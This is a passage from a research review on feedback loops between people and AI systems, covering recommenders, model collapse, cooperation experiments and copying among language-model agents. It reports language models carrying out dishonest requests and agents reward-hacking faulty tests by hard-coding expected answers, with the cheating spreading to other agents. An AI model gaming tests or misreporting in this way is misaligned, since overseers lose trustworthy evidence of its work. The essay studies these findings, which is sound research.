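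If tastes can change, a system trained to maximise engagement can either find content that suits users or make users easier to satisfy. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested this with simulated users who all started with similar tastes. A recommender could get more engagement from users with certain other tastes because they chose more predictably.

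Carroll and colleagues compared a recommender trained for immediate engagement with one trained for long-term engagement. They also trained a third, which lost reward for recommending content that would not have suited users' original tastes or the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. The table shows the value of the content users chose, measured by three standards.

| Training goal | Users' changed tastes | Their original tastes | Their tastes after random recommendations |
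|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The second recommender got the most engagement, but from people who would have found its recommendations worthless by their original tastes. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they built the simulation so that shifting tastes would increase engagement. It therefore shows that this incentive can lead a recommender to change people's tastes, but not how often that happens. Their standards are also debatable, since someone who has learned to enjoy opera may be glad of the change.

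The paper describes the engagement lost to the penalty as slight, but engagement is about 30 per cent lower than with the unpenalised system. A company that kept whichever recommender got the most engagement would drop the penalised one.

### Retraining compared with selection

Ordinary retraining adjusts one system to its latest data, without comparing it with rivals. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that adding selection among rival systems can bring out behaviour that ordinary training does not.

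In one test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past self. Defecting adds 0.5 to the present reward, and cooperating adds 1 to the next one. Krueger and colleagues trained learners to maximise only the present reward, so the learners should defect. Cooperation represents the behaviour developers don't want, which is accepting a worse result now to change the environment and do better later.

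Learners trained in the ordinary way almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then used population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often became cooperative, because a learner that always cooperates averages 0 per round and one that always defects averages −0.5. Each learner's own objective still covered only the present round.

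A simulated news service gave similar results. Users became more interested in the topics it showed them, and those who disliked its choices used it less. When 20 recommenders copied one another, their predictions became accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of people who stayed also changed faster and further.

Companies that test several recommenders and keep the one with the best figures may be doing something similar. If the test lasts long enough for users to change, it can favour a recommender that changes them, even if nobody trained it to do so. Retraining alone isn't completely safe either. In three of five Q-learning runs, a learner kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time without copying between learners.

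Krueger and colleagues also tried moving learners between environments, so that the benefit of a learner's influence on its environment went to the next learner placed there. This largely solved the problem in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

### Recommending places in a city

Recommendations can make each person's choices more varied but also more like other people's. Mauro, Minici and Pappalardo (2026) simulated this in *The urban impact of AI*, using records of 1,083 people's visits to 23,459 venues in New York City. They trained recommenders on 210 days of real visits and simulated the next 94 days.

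Each simulated visit kept the type of venue, such as a restaurant, from the person's real visit. The person followed the recommender with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate. Otherwise, the person either returned to a familiar place or explored a new one, usually nearby. The recommender retrained every week on both real and simulated visits.

Mauro and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all venues get equally many visits and rises as visits concentrate on fewer venues. With a deep-learning recommender called MultiVAE and full adoption, the average coefficient for one person's visits fell from about 0.2 to 0.09. The coefficient for the whole city rose by about 47 per cent, to 0.7, because the new places people tried were largely the same ones. The most popular tenth of venues accounted for 33 per cent of the links between people and venues in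 the real data and 57 per cent of the new links in the simulation.

The result depended on the algorithm. The table compares each algorithm's effect on inequality between venues with its accuracy before the simulation, measured by how well 20 recommendations predicted real later visits.

| Recommender | Accuracy | Inequality between venues |
|---|---|---|
| ItemKNN | 17.0% | Slightly lower |
| UserKNN | 17.3% | Much higher |
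| Matrix factorisation | 18.7% | Much higher |
| MultiVAE | 19.0% | Much higher |
| PGN | 21.6% | Much higher |
| BPRMF | 22.6% | Slightly lower, except at full adoption |
| LightGCN | 27.7% | Slightly lower, except at full adoption |

The two most accurate recommenders were not among those that concentrated visits most, so companies that select for accuracy would not necessarily increase concentration. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), a study of Netflix, gives a possible reason. In its model, when a recommender can't predict which title would suit a user best, it recommends a popular one, so better recommendations move people away from popular titles.

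The simulation probably overstates the contrast with a city without recommenders. Simulated people who explore on their own favour areas with many venues, but a venue's popularity doesn't affect their choice. Real people also hear about popular restaurants from friends and guidebooks. It is also unclear how much the loop itself matters, because retraining daily instead of weekly gave similar results.

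Popular places can also fill up, which the simulation ignores. *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (2026) uses a similar design over about three years, but its recommender stops suggesting a venue for the rest of the week once the venue reaches capacity.

### Machine culture and training on model output

Generative AI adds another feedback route, because its outputs can directly become training data. In *Machine Culture*, Brinkmann and colleagues (2023) define the term as culture that machines mediate or generate. They argue that AI affects all three parts of cultural evolution: generative models produce new variants, chatbots pass on what people know, and recommenders influence which variants people see and copy.

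A model that trains only on its own output can lose variety even if nobody prefers one output to another. Suppose that one in 1,000 of a model's images shows a rare style, and the next model trains on 1,000 of its images chosen at random. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them shows the style, and a model trained without it may never produce it again. Over many rounds, such losses contribute to model collapse, in which models get worse by training on generated data. The process resembles random copying in a finite population.

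Real data can prevent this. An earlier proof showed that retraining can be stable when generated data makes up no more than a third of the training set. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, extended this result to any share below 100 per cent, provided that training starts near the best available model and that this model is close enough to the real data.

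### When users choose which outputs survive

People usually don't publish everything a model produces. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four images for each request, and users choose which to enlarge. A public dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged images, and later models can train on them.

Ferbach and colleagues model this curation by giving each output x a reward r(x), which represents how much users like it. If users choose among many outputs and the next model trains only on their choices, the share of each output becomes

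new share = old share × e^r(x) / (average of e^r in the population).

This process has the same form as the discrete-time replicator equation used to model evolution, with e^r as fitness. Outputs vary, users choose among them, and the next model learns to reproduce the mix they chose. Ferbach and colleagues compare the process with training on human feedback rather than with evolution.

The competition here, though, is between outputs of one model, not between rival AI designs. A monopolist's model would change in the same way, even if users could not switch to another.

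Suppose 10 per cent of a model's images are in style A, the rest are in style B, and users are twice as likely to choose any given image in style A. A's share rises to 18 per cent after one round of retraining, 78 per cent after five and 99 per cent after ten. If users choose among only four images, it rises to only 15 per cent in the first round. In the long run, only the outputs with the highest reward remain. If several kinds share the highest reward, they keep their original proportions relative to each other.

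Adding real data in every round counteracts the loss of variety, much as steady immigration from the original population would, so the loss is not inevitable. If half of each training set is real data, with 10 per cent of that data in style A, A's share settles at 25 per cent. If only a tenth of the set is real, A's share settles at 82 per cent.

Differences in taste also help preserve both styles, because users who like the rarer one keep choosing it. The formula gives everyone the same reward for each output. Suppose instead that half the users prefer A two to one, half prefer B two to one, and both groups contribute the same number of images. A then rises from 10 to about 12 per cent in the first round and eventually settles at 50 per cent.

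*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found, in experiments on small images, that a limited amount of real data was not enough to protect a model from people who choose outputs in order to damage it. Without attackers, the model produced more and more images of aeroplanes, the class with the highest reward.

People's preferences may also shift toward what models produce. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let a generative model and its users' preferences influence each other. If the model is trained only on curated output, one output eventually dominates, and which one depends on initial advantages. Its eventual popularity is then poor evidence that people would have preferred it originally. With enough reference data from outside the loop, the system reaches the same equilibrium wherever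 it starts.

### The lock-in hypothesis

The same kind of loop could affect beliefs. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them with apparent authority, and then learn them again from people who have become more confident in them. They call it lock-in when a belief becomes dominant and new evidence can hardly change it.

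In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI system estimate an unknown number. Each person makes noisy measurements and combines them with what the AI system reports. The AI system combines everyone's reports, but people treat its answer as independent evidence. They therefore count their own earlier beliefs twice, and the next round repeats the mistake. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI system gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight that people give to the AI system's. Lock-in occurs if

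(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

Above this threshold, confidence grows so fast that early measurements outweigh all later ones. Below it, everyone's estimate approaches the truth. (The printed theorem uses the symbol for people's private estimates, which always approach the truth. The result applies to their combined beliefs.)

Qiu and colleagues consider the condition weak, because with 100 people it holds if both weights are above 0.1. But this assumes that the AI system adds up everyone's confidence. If it instead gave each of the 100 people a weight of 1/100, as in an average, lock-in would require people to trust the AI system more than themselves. They acknowledge that trust in each person's opinion tends to fall as groups grow. The theorem also counts a belief as false if it differs from the truth at all, so a group could lock in an estimate that was nearly right.

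They next simulated 100 people with a language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, and had them discuss four controversial topics from Reddit. In each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority", which was the same model with access to all their opinions. Opinions on every topic converged near one end of the scale. This may partly reflect the model's leanings, since it played every role, and the simulated people received no new evidence from outside the group.

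Laboratory experiments suggest that AI can amplify people's biases. Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of the loop in ordinary use by analysing WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over a year. The variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in users' messages declined over time with GPT-4 but increased with GPT-3.5-turbo. On their main measure of variety, the trend turned downwards at all three model updates for which they had data. When they followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two of the effects were statistically significant.

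Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and acknowledge that they don't know why variety fell. An update could narrow what people write about simply because the new model answers differently, even if earlier users had no effect on its training. AI would then be influencing people, but this would not be evidence of a feedback loop.

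## Experiments with people and with language models

Most models of hybrid populations assume that people respond only to payoffs, so a person in these models treats an AI partner as they would treat another person with the same strategy. Experimenters can test this by having people play the same game with both kinds of partner. They can also test what the models assume about delegation, feedback loops and copying among AI agents, although few experiments let both the people and the AI change.

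### Cooperation with machines and with people

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) had 1,013 people each play one of four games once, for points worth two cents each. Participants knew whether their partner was a person or an AI agent, and the agents' choices imitated those of people. In the trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player choose between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves with nothing for the first player. Chicken, another of the four games, has the same structure as the snowdrift game.

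| Game and role | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with AI | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

People expected AI agents to cooperate about as often as humans, so mistrust doesn't explain why they cooperated less with AI. They cooperated less when they could gain by exploiting the AI. In the stag hunt, where players lose points by defecting against a cooperator, the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Participants also felt guilty about exploiting people but not AI.

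The evidence is much stronger for the trust game than for the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests for those two games, and with two-sided tests both gaps would narrowly miss significance at the usual 5 per cent level.

A second player who cared only about their score would always take the 100 points. People took them about a quarter of the time when playing with a person and about two thirds of the time when playing with an AI agent. Models in which only payoffs matter therefore describe how people treat AI agents better than how they treat each other.

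This could affect which designs survive. At these rates, an AI agent that plays the first role and trusts people earns about 24 points on average (34 per cent of 70), less than the 30 it would get by ending the game. A person who trusts another person earns about 53. If owners kept the agents that earned the most points, they would drop the ones that trust people.

Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the machine*, got a different result for one-shot games. In their laboratory experiment, people played prisoner's dilemmas against other people or against artificial agents that acted on behalf of a human. The kind of partner made no difference in one-shot games, but in repeated games people cooperated less with the artificial agents. People were more likely to defect against an artificial agent they expected to cooperate, even though a human would bear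 the loss.

The two studies may disagree less than they appear to, because the gap Karpus and colleagues found in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma is uncertain. It is also possible that people hesitate to exploit an agent when a human is behind it, but hesitate less once they have seen it keep cooperating.

Other studies mostly report similar results. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites a survey of more than 90 experiments in which people tended to act more selfishly when computer players were present, and could often exploit those players. Karpus and colleagues cite repeated-game experiments in which algorithms got people to cooperate only while people believed their partner was human.

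However, the size of the gap varies. In one comparison, people in the United States cooperated less with artificial partners than with human ones, while people in Japan cooperated equally with both. The agent's design matters too. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024), 1,152 participants exchanged messages with their partners before playing prisoner's dilemmas. AI agents closed the gap when they had a "fair" persona, which balanced their own interest against the common one but slightly favoured their own. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, also found high cooperation when 126 people could chat with an AI partner based on GPT-5.2 during repeated games.

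Modellers could allow for this by giving people a separate willingness to exploit machines that varies with the game, the culture and the agent. A single fixed penalty for all AI would not fit the results for Japan or for fair agents. None of these experiments shows whether people who meet a generous AI agent copy its behaviour with other people, which is how Samaritan AI is supposed to spread cooperation.

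### Bots in groups

Simple agents with fixed behaviour can help a group of people in practice as well as in theory. In 2017 Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis published an experiment with 4,000 people in networks of 20 players. Each player had to choose a colour different from their neighbours'. In most networks, three players were bots. When the bots had central positions and chose at random 10 per cent of the time, the median time to a solution fell by 55.6 per cent.

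The random choices probably helped because a network can get stuck in an arrangement that nobody can improve by changing only their own colour. A bot's occasional "mistake" forces its neighbours to try something else. Han and colleagues cite the result as evidence that very simple agents can improve human coordination.

The colour game is not a social dilemma, though, because no player gains from a neighbour's failure. Its results support the assumption that a few fixed agents can change a whole group's behaviour, and they support network models' emphasis on where those agents are in the network. They do not support the claim that unconditional helpers make people more generous.

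AI can also affect a group in which nobody visibly uses it. In *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) studied people who could not use AI themselves but sometimes knew that others in their group were allowed to consult it. This knowledge alone lowered their contributions in a public goods game and their effort in a weakest-link game, in which the group's result depends on the member who makes the least effort.

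The share of conditional cooperators, people willing to contribute if others did, hardly changed. But people expected others to contribute less, and they thought a smaller contribution was appropriate. They also felt more distant from people who might use AI. Conditional cooperators therefore most likely gave less because they expected others to give less.

Most evolutionary models leave out this effect. In them, AI changes human behaviour through the payoffs it produces or the example it sets, so AI that nobody has used yet should change nothing. But if people contribute as much as they expect others to, pessimism about AI can lower cooperation even when the AI would have advised full cooperation.

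### Delegation and dishonesty

Experiments suggest that people may want different things when an agent acts for them than when they act themselves. Models of delegation usually assume instead that the agent acts as its owner would, perhaps with some errors.

Delegating to artificial agents can also help groups cooperate. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* is the journal version of the experiment in which participants chose cooperative agents more often than theory predicted. Groups reached the target more often when members delegated than when they played for themselves. The improvement was smaller in groups that mixed people and agents, and participants wrongly expected agents to contribute less than people. The experiment suggests that delegation can work as a commitment, because participants who have chosen an agent cannot give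 in to temptation or react to a disappointing round.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, found that people can be less honest when they delegate a task to AI. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported. Honest reports earned 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes earned 60. Some participants made the reports themselves, and others instructed a simple program to do it. The first study had 597 participants. A second study, in which 801 participants could choose whether to delegate, produced very similar results.

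| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll personally | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions make cheating easier because people don't have to say exactly what they want. The percentages exaggerate the differences somewhat because only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest. Someone who chose at random would have been counted as honest 14 per cent of the time, about as often as the participants were. But the main findings held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the reported numbers instead of these categories.

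In further studies, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and AI agents. In the die-roll version, 390 participants took part, and about a quarter of their instructions were to cheat to some degree, with similar shares for human and AI agents. In a tax version, participants told AI agents to declare slightly less income than they told human agents to declare (82.9 per cent against 85.0 per cent).

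Human and AI agents differed far more in their behaviour than in the instructions they received. People carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of requests to cheat fully, although they lost money by refusing. Language models carried out about 95 per cent in the die-roll version and 60 per cent in the tax version. The best remedy was to add an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of each user's request, while general reminders about honesty often failed. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems.

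In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues came close to observing selection. Participants who could pick an agent after seeing its past reports preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine. They were also more likely to pick a fully dishonest agent if it was a machine. This directly supports Hendrycks's claim that users will favour agents with weaker limits, but under the conditions most favourable to it, since a dishonest agent earned more and nobody faced a fine or a damaged reputation.

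People could also respond by not delegating at all. After trying both delegating the task and doing it themselves, 74 per cent of participants in the die-roll and tax studies said they would rather do it themselves in future. In a market, this preference would reduce the number of agents without making the remaining ones more honest, especially as it was strongest among honest participants.

Delegation does not seem to make people less considerate in general. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people scored 0.53 on an index of prosocial behaviour when their partner had chosen to let a language model decide and 0.55 when the model had taken over at random, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models of delegation therefore correctly assume that what an agent does depends on its owner, but they should also include the interface's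 influence on what the owner asks for.

### Whether interaction amplifies bias

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested whether a small human bias can grow by passing through an AI system. Across all their experiments they had 1,401 participants. The central experiment had three steps:

1. Fifty people judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time.
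2. Glickman and Sharot trained an image classifier on these answers. It answered "more sad" 65 per cent of the time.
3. A new group of 50 people did the task and saw the classifier's answer after giving their own. Their initial answers had been "more sad" 50 per cent of the time before they met the classifier. This rose to 56 per cent on average and to 61 per cent in the last of six blocks.

Participants' answers did not shift significantly when other people's answers replaced the classifier's. The classifier had more influence partly because its answers were more biased and partly because people knew it was AI. The figure in the last block was only 55 per cent when Glickman and Sharot told participants that the classifier was a person, and about 55 per cent when they presented human answers as coming from AI.

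The classifier amplified the bias because the human answers were noisy. Glickman and Sharot retrained it on labels that were correct except for a 3-point bias towards "more sad", and its own bias was also 3 points. When they added the same bias to random labels, the classifier answered "more sad" every time. If the other information in the data is poor, a classifier can reduce its errors by always guessing the more common answer.

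Whether bias grows in such a loop depends on how much of it each side passes on. In the main experiment, the classifier multiplied a bias of 3.1 points by about five, and people then took on about 42 per cent of the classifier's bias. The product of these two rates is about 2.1, so the bias roughly doubled in one trip around the loop. With accurate labels, the classifier would multiply the bias by one, and the product would be 0.42. If these rates stayed constant, the bias would shrink by more than half on each trip. Qiu and colleagues' lock-in condition also multiplies people's influence on AI by AI's influence on people.

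Nobody has shown that the rates stay constant. Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the classifier on the last group's answers, so they followed the bias from people to AI and back to people only once. Their experiment supports both of these links in the models of retraining, but does not test whether the bias levels off or keeps growing when retraining is repeated.

AI influence can also improve judgement. In another task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots went to the right, and an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their average bias from 0.6 to 2.7. The participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two effects were equally large by Glickman and Sharot's measures.

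In a third experiment, people saw images of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85 per cent of which showed white men. Participants picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 32 per cent of the time before seeing the images and 38 per cent of the time afterwards. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no increase.

Glickman and Sharot repeated several of these findings in their own follow-up experiments. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports an independent test of the link from AI to people, using a different task. In four experiments, 782 participants looked at photographs of strangers and chose character traits for them, first alone and then with what they believed was AI advice. Stereotypical advice strengthened participants' gender stereotypes.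 Advice that contradicted the stereotypes reversed the original bias, but it influenced participants less than stereotypical advice did.

If people adopt advice more readily when it fits what they already believe, a biased system and an equally strong corrective one do not cancel out. This asymmetry is consistent with the recommender models that assume biased assimilation. It also suggests that a feedback loop between people and AI systems would favour existing stereotypes even if developers supplied both kinds of system in equal numbers.

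Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the effect lasts. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* uses a design that could begin to answer this. Participants classified tissue samples with help from an AI system that was consistently wrong about one type of sample, then classified more samples without it. Participants acquired less of the AI's bias when they were warned about AI errors. But the second phase directly followed the first and included only five samples of the type the AI got wrong, so it can show that a bias persists after the advice stops, but not that it lasts until the next week.

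### Language models as competitors

The experiments so far let people change while the AI's behaviour stays fixed. Researchers can also study language models that compete with or learn from each other, usually without human participants.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write programs that played games for them. Each model could read its opponent's previous program before writing its next one. All the players used the same model, Kimi K2, with one of three instructions:

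- Maximise your payoff.
- Maximise your payoff without deceiving or exploiting the other player.
- Maximise your payoff, using deception where it helps.

Every pairing played ten times, with ten rounds of rewriting each time. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then put the average payoffs into the replicator equation to work out which type would spread.

The outcome depended on the game. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and of deceptive agents were both stable, so the starting mix would determine which prevailed. The programs became simpler over time, and many resembled tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, players move around a grid, gain a point for each coin of their own colour and lose two points whenever the opponent takes one. In this game, plain payoff maximisers took over from almost any starting mix, and the cooperative and deceptive agents died out.

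These results support the theoretical claim that no disposition is best everywhere. They also show that deception is not automatically an advantage, since the deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. But no agent gained or lost copies during the experiment. Selection was only calculated with an equation, and the calculation assumes that game payoffs determine how many copies people make of each agent.

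Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tested whether language models can recognise who cooperates, as Discriminatory AI must. They gave the models the code of 239 strategies and asked whether each would always cooperate with a cooperator for ten rounds. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the strategies' names were hidden. If Discriminatory AI misjudged 12 per cent of both cooperators and defectors, the earlier example with 100 people, b = 4 and c = 1 would need 51 agents instead of 35. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes with code, but Discriminatory AI would have to judge people without seeing any code.

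### Copying between language models

Cultural evolution requires behaviour to pass from one agent to another. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), language models played a donation game over several generations. The more successful half of each generation survived, and new agents wrote their strategies after seeing those of the survivors. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents achieved higher average scores than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which did better than groups of GPT-4o agents. The copying rule was the same for all three, so it did not by itself determine whether cooperation would evolve. Results also varied between runs of the same model.

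In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how agents copy behavior that their instructions forbid. The 17 experiments included 20,111 agents, most of them using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The agent could submit honest code, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that produced the test's expected answer.

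When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94 per cent of those who saw a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted then cheated themselves, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. The comparison may overstate the effect of seeing a cheat, because teammates worked on the same problem and some problems are probably easier to cheat on.

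Another of Vaid's experiments avoids this difficulty by controlling the number of accepted cheats in the record. Adding one accepted cheat to a record that had none raised cheating from 44 to 96 per cent for gpt-5.6-luna, from 9 to 86 per cent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra. The starting rate of 44 per cent for gpt-5.6-luna is far above the 7 per cent for agents working alone. The likely reason is a sentence telling agents that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. That sentence led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat without any example to copy.

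Success made agents more likely to copy a cheat, but they also copied cheats that had failed. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34 per cent of the agents who then saw a cheat also cheated. The usual rule in evolutionary models that better results attract more imitators therefore describes these agents fairly well, but a rejected cheat can also spread because it still shows other agents how to pass the test.

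Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. After Vaid planted a single cheater, the share of agents who cheated on one problem rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12 per cent. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so whether a behaviour spreads can evidently depend as much on the task as on the network.

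Agents picked up cheating much less from a predecessor's notes than from seeing an accepted cheat in their own conversation. Those who had seen one cheated on 70 per cent of new problems later in the same conversation, against 32 per cent for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent. The models' weights never changed, so the habit spread only within a conversation or a team. It would become part of an AI design only if developers trained on the accepted work or if agents kept it in a lasting shared memory.

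Unlike the other models, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Its own work still failed the system's tests, while the cheats passed. A company that kept whichever agents passed the most tests would replace it with a model that cheated, which is the kind of selection Müller, Steels and Szathmáry fear in the breeder scenario. Reading the reports would lead a company to keep Claude Opus 5.5 instead.

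### Sessions and generations

Allan and colleagues' sessions lasted about 20 minutes, and participants in the die-roll studies could earn at most 60 cents from their reports. Such short, low-stakes experiments can show whether people exploit a machine or adopt its bias. Selection on AI designs takes far longer, because people must repeatedly copy some designs more than others. Suppose a design starts with a share of 1 per cent and gains 5 per cent on its rival with each new version. It would need about 94 versions to reach half the population, or more than 23 years at one version every three months.

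Researchers cannot estimate longer-term effects by extending the trend they see in a single session. In Glickman and Sharot's main experiment, the share of "more sad" answers rose by about two points per block. At that rate it would reach 100 per cent after about 20 more blocks, although the classifier gave that answer only 65 per cent of the time. The increase would presumably level off, but six blocks are too few to show where.

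People also learn how to use AI over time. Earlier research found that, on average, human–AI teams did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. In October 2026 the Max Planck Institute for Human Development described a reanalysis suggesting that this conclusion was too pessimistic, in *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*. Results from a short session with an unfamiliar system may therefore reflect inexperience as much as any lasting effect of the system.

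The greatest difficulty is that short-term and long-term effects can be opposite. In the earlier two-sided example with Samaritan and discriminatory agents, human cooperation fell before it recovered. An experiment that ended during the decline would correctly show that people were exploiting the agents, but it would miss the recovery because the experimenter had fixed the mix of agents in advance.

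## What deployed systems show about mutual influence and selection

People have used chatbots and Go programs long enough for researchers to see slow changes that a laboratory session would miss. But nobody assigned people to use them at random, so researchers have to find comparison groups in the data. Most of this evidence is about how AI changes people. Much of the evidence on how people change AI comes from the developers themselves.

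### Words people picked up from chatbots

Research papers now use "delve" more often, but a model may have written those sentences, so unscripted speech is a better test of whether people's own vocabulary has changed. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) transcribed 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier had judged spontaneous, the latest from April 2026. They compared the share of episodes containing "delve" with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT neither overuses nor underuses and whose earlier use followed a similar trend.

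| Podcast category | 13–18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 44% above the control | 15% below |
| Education | 32% above | 11% below |
| Business | 31% above | 30% below |
| Sample of all categories | 9% above | 35% below |

Use of the word rose most where people probably used ChatGPT most, and fell slightly in sports podcasts. For science and technology podcasts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rise is 22 to 63 per cent. In the sample of all categories, the evidence is stronger for the later fall than for the earlier rise, so the general public may have avoided the word more than it adopted it.

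Words other than "delve" were also affected. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, and the increase was clear for 13 of them. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed more common. Yakura and colleagues repeated the calculation for 28 earlier dates and found almost no change, so a long-running trend is unlikely to explain the increases.

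The podcasts also provide evidence about why "delve" declined, which is disputed. Its use in the podcasts fell below the old level. If newer models had simply stopped supplying the word, its use should have only returned to that level. Speakers could in principle be copying newer models, which use "delve" less than people do. But other words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer in speech, which makes it more likely that speakers deliberately avoided "delve". Trends in speech and writing may also diverge. "Underscore" declined in the podcasts but kept rising in CHI papers, perhaps because models were writing more of the papers.

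An experiment with 496 people tested the mechanism directly. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot secretly instructed to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent of the time, and only 15 participants had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. The effect is about as large as in studies of two people talking, so machines don't seem unusually persuasive in this respect, but one model talks to millions of people.

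"Delve" therefore shows influence in both directions, since OpenAI's later models also dropped the word, but it does not show selection between models.

### Customer service

The University of Birmingham's *Interacting with customer service AI can make people act more like robots* describes a framework in which customers mirror human-like robots and gradually come to see themselves differently, which the researchers call "robotoid humanness". Based on this research, newspapers and websites reported in 2026 that customer-service AI was making people talk like machines, but the research does not measure anyone's speech. Tangermann (2026) acknowledges in *Alarming Study Suggests That Using AI Is Turning Humans More Robotic* that nobody has yet tested the framework in the real world.

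*Generative AI at Work* (2023) examines a company that gave its support staff, most of them in the Philippines, an AI tool that suggests replies. The staff followed about 38 per cent of the suggestions on average, and their productivity rose by 15 per cent.

The study also compares the texts that more and less skilled staff wrote, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical in meaning. The similarity between the two groups stayed at 0.55 without the tool and rose to 0.61 with it. A skilled worker's own texts from before and after the tool's arrival had a similarity of 0.67, so the rise covered about half the gap between 0.55 and that level.

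Less skilled staff changed their writing more, which suggests that they were coming to write like their skilled colleagues. If so, they were picking up a human style through the tool, which had learned largely from those colleagues' conversations. However, the measured change includes text that staff copied from the tool, and customers may have brought different problems over time. The study describes the result as only suggestive.

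Outages gave a rough test of whether staff had learned from the tool. Without it, those who had used it for three months still handled chats faster than they had before its introduction, while those who had used it for one month were hardly any faster. The improvement appeared only among staff who had followed many of its suggestions. These estimates are noisy, though, and they measure speed rather than style.

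This workplace has a complete feedback loop because the staff's conversations become training data for the tool. The best staff gained little from the tool but followed its suggestions more and more, and they may have put less effort into finding new solutions for it to learn from. So far the tool shows no sign of getting worse. Staff who started with a later version improved as much in their first month as those who started with an earlier one.

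### Go after AlphaGo

In Go, influence runs close to one way, from AI to people. AlphaGo's successors learned by playing against themselves, without human games, so changes in how people play don't reach these programs through their training data. Go also has unusually good records.

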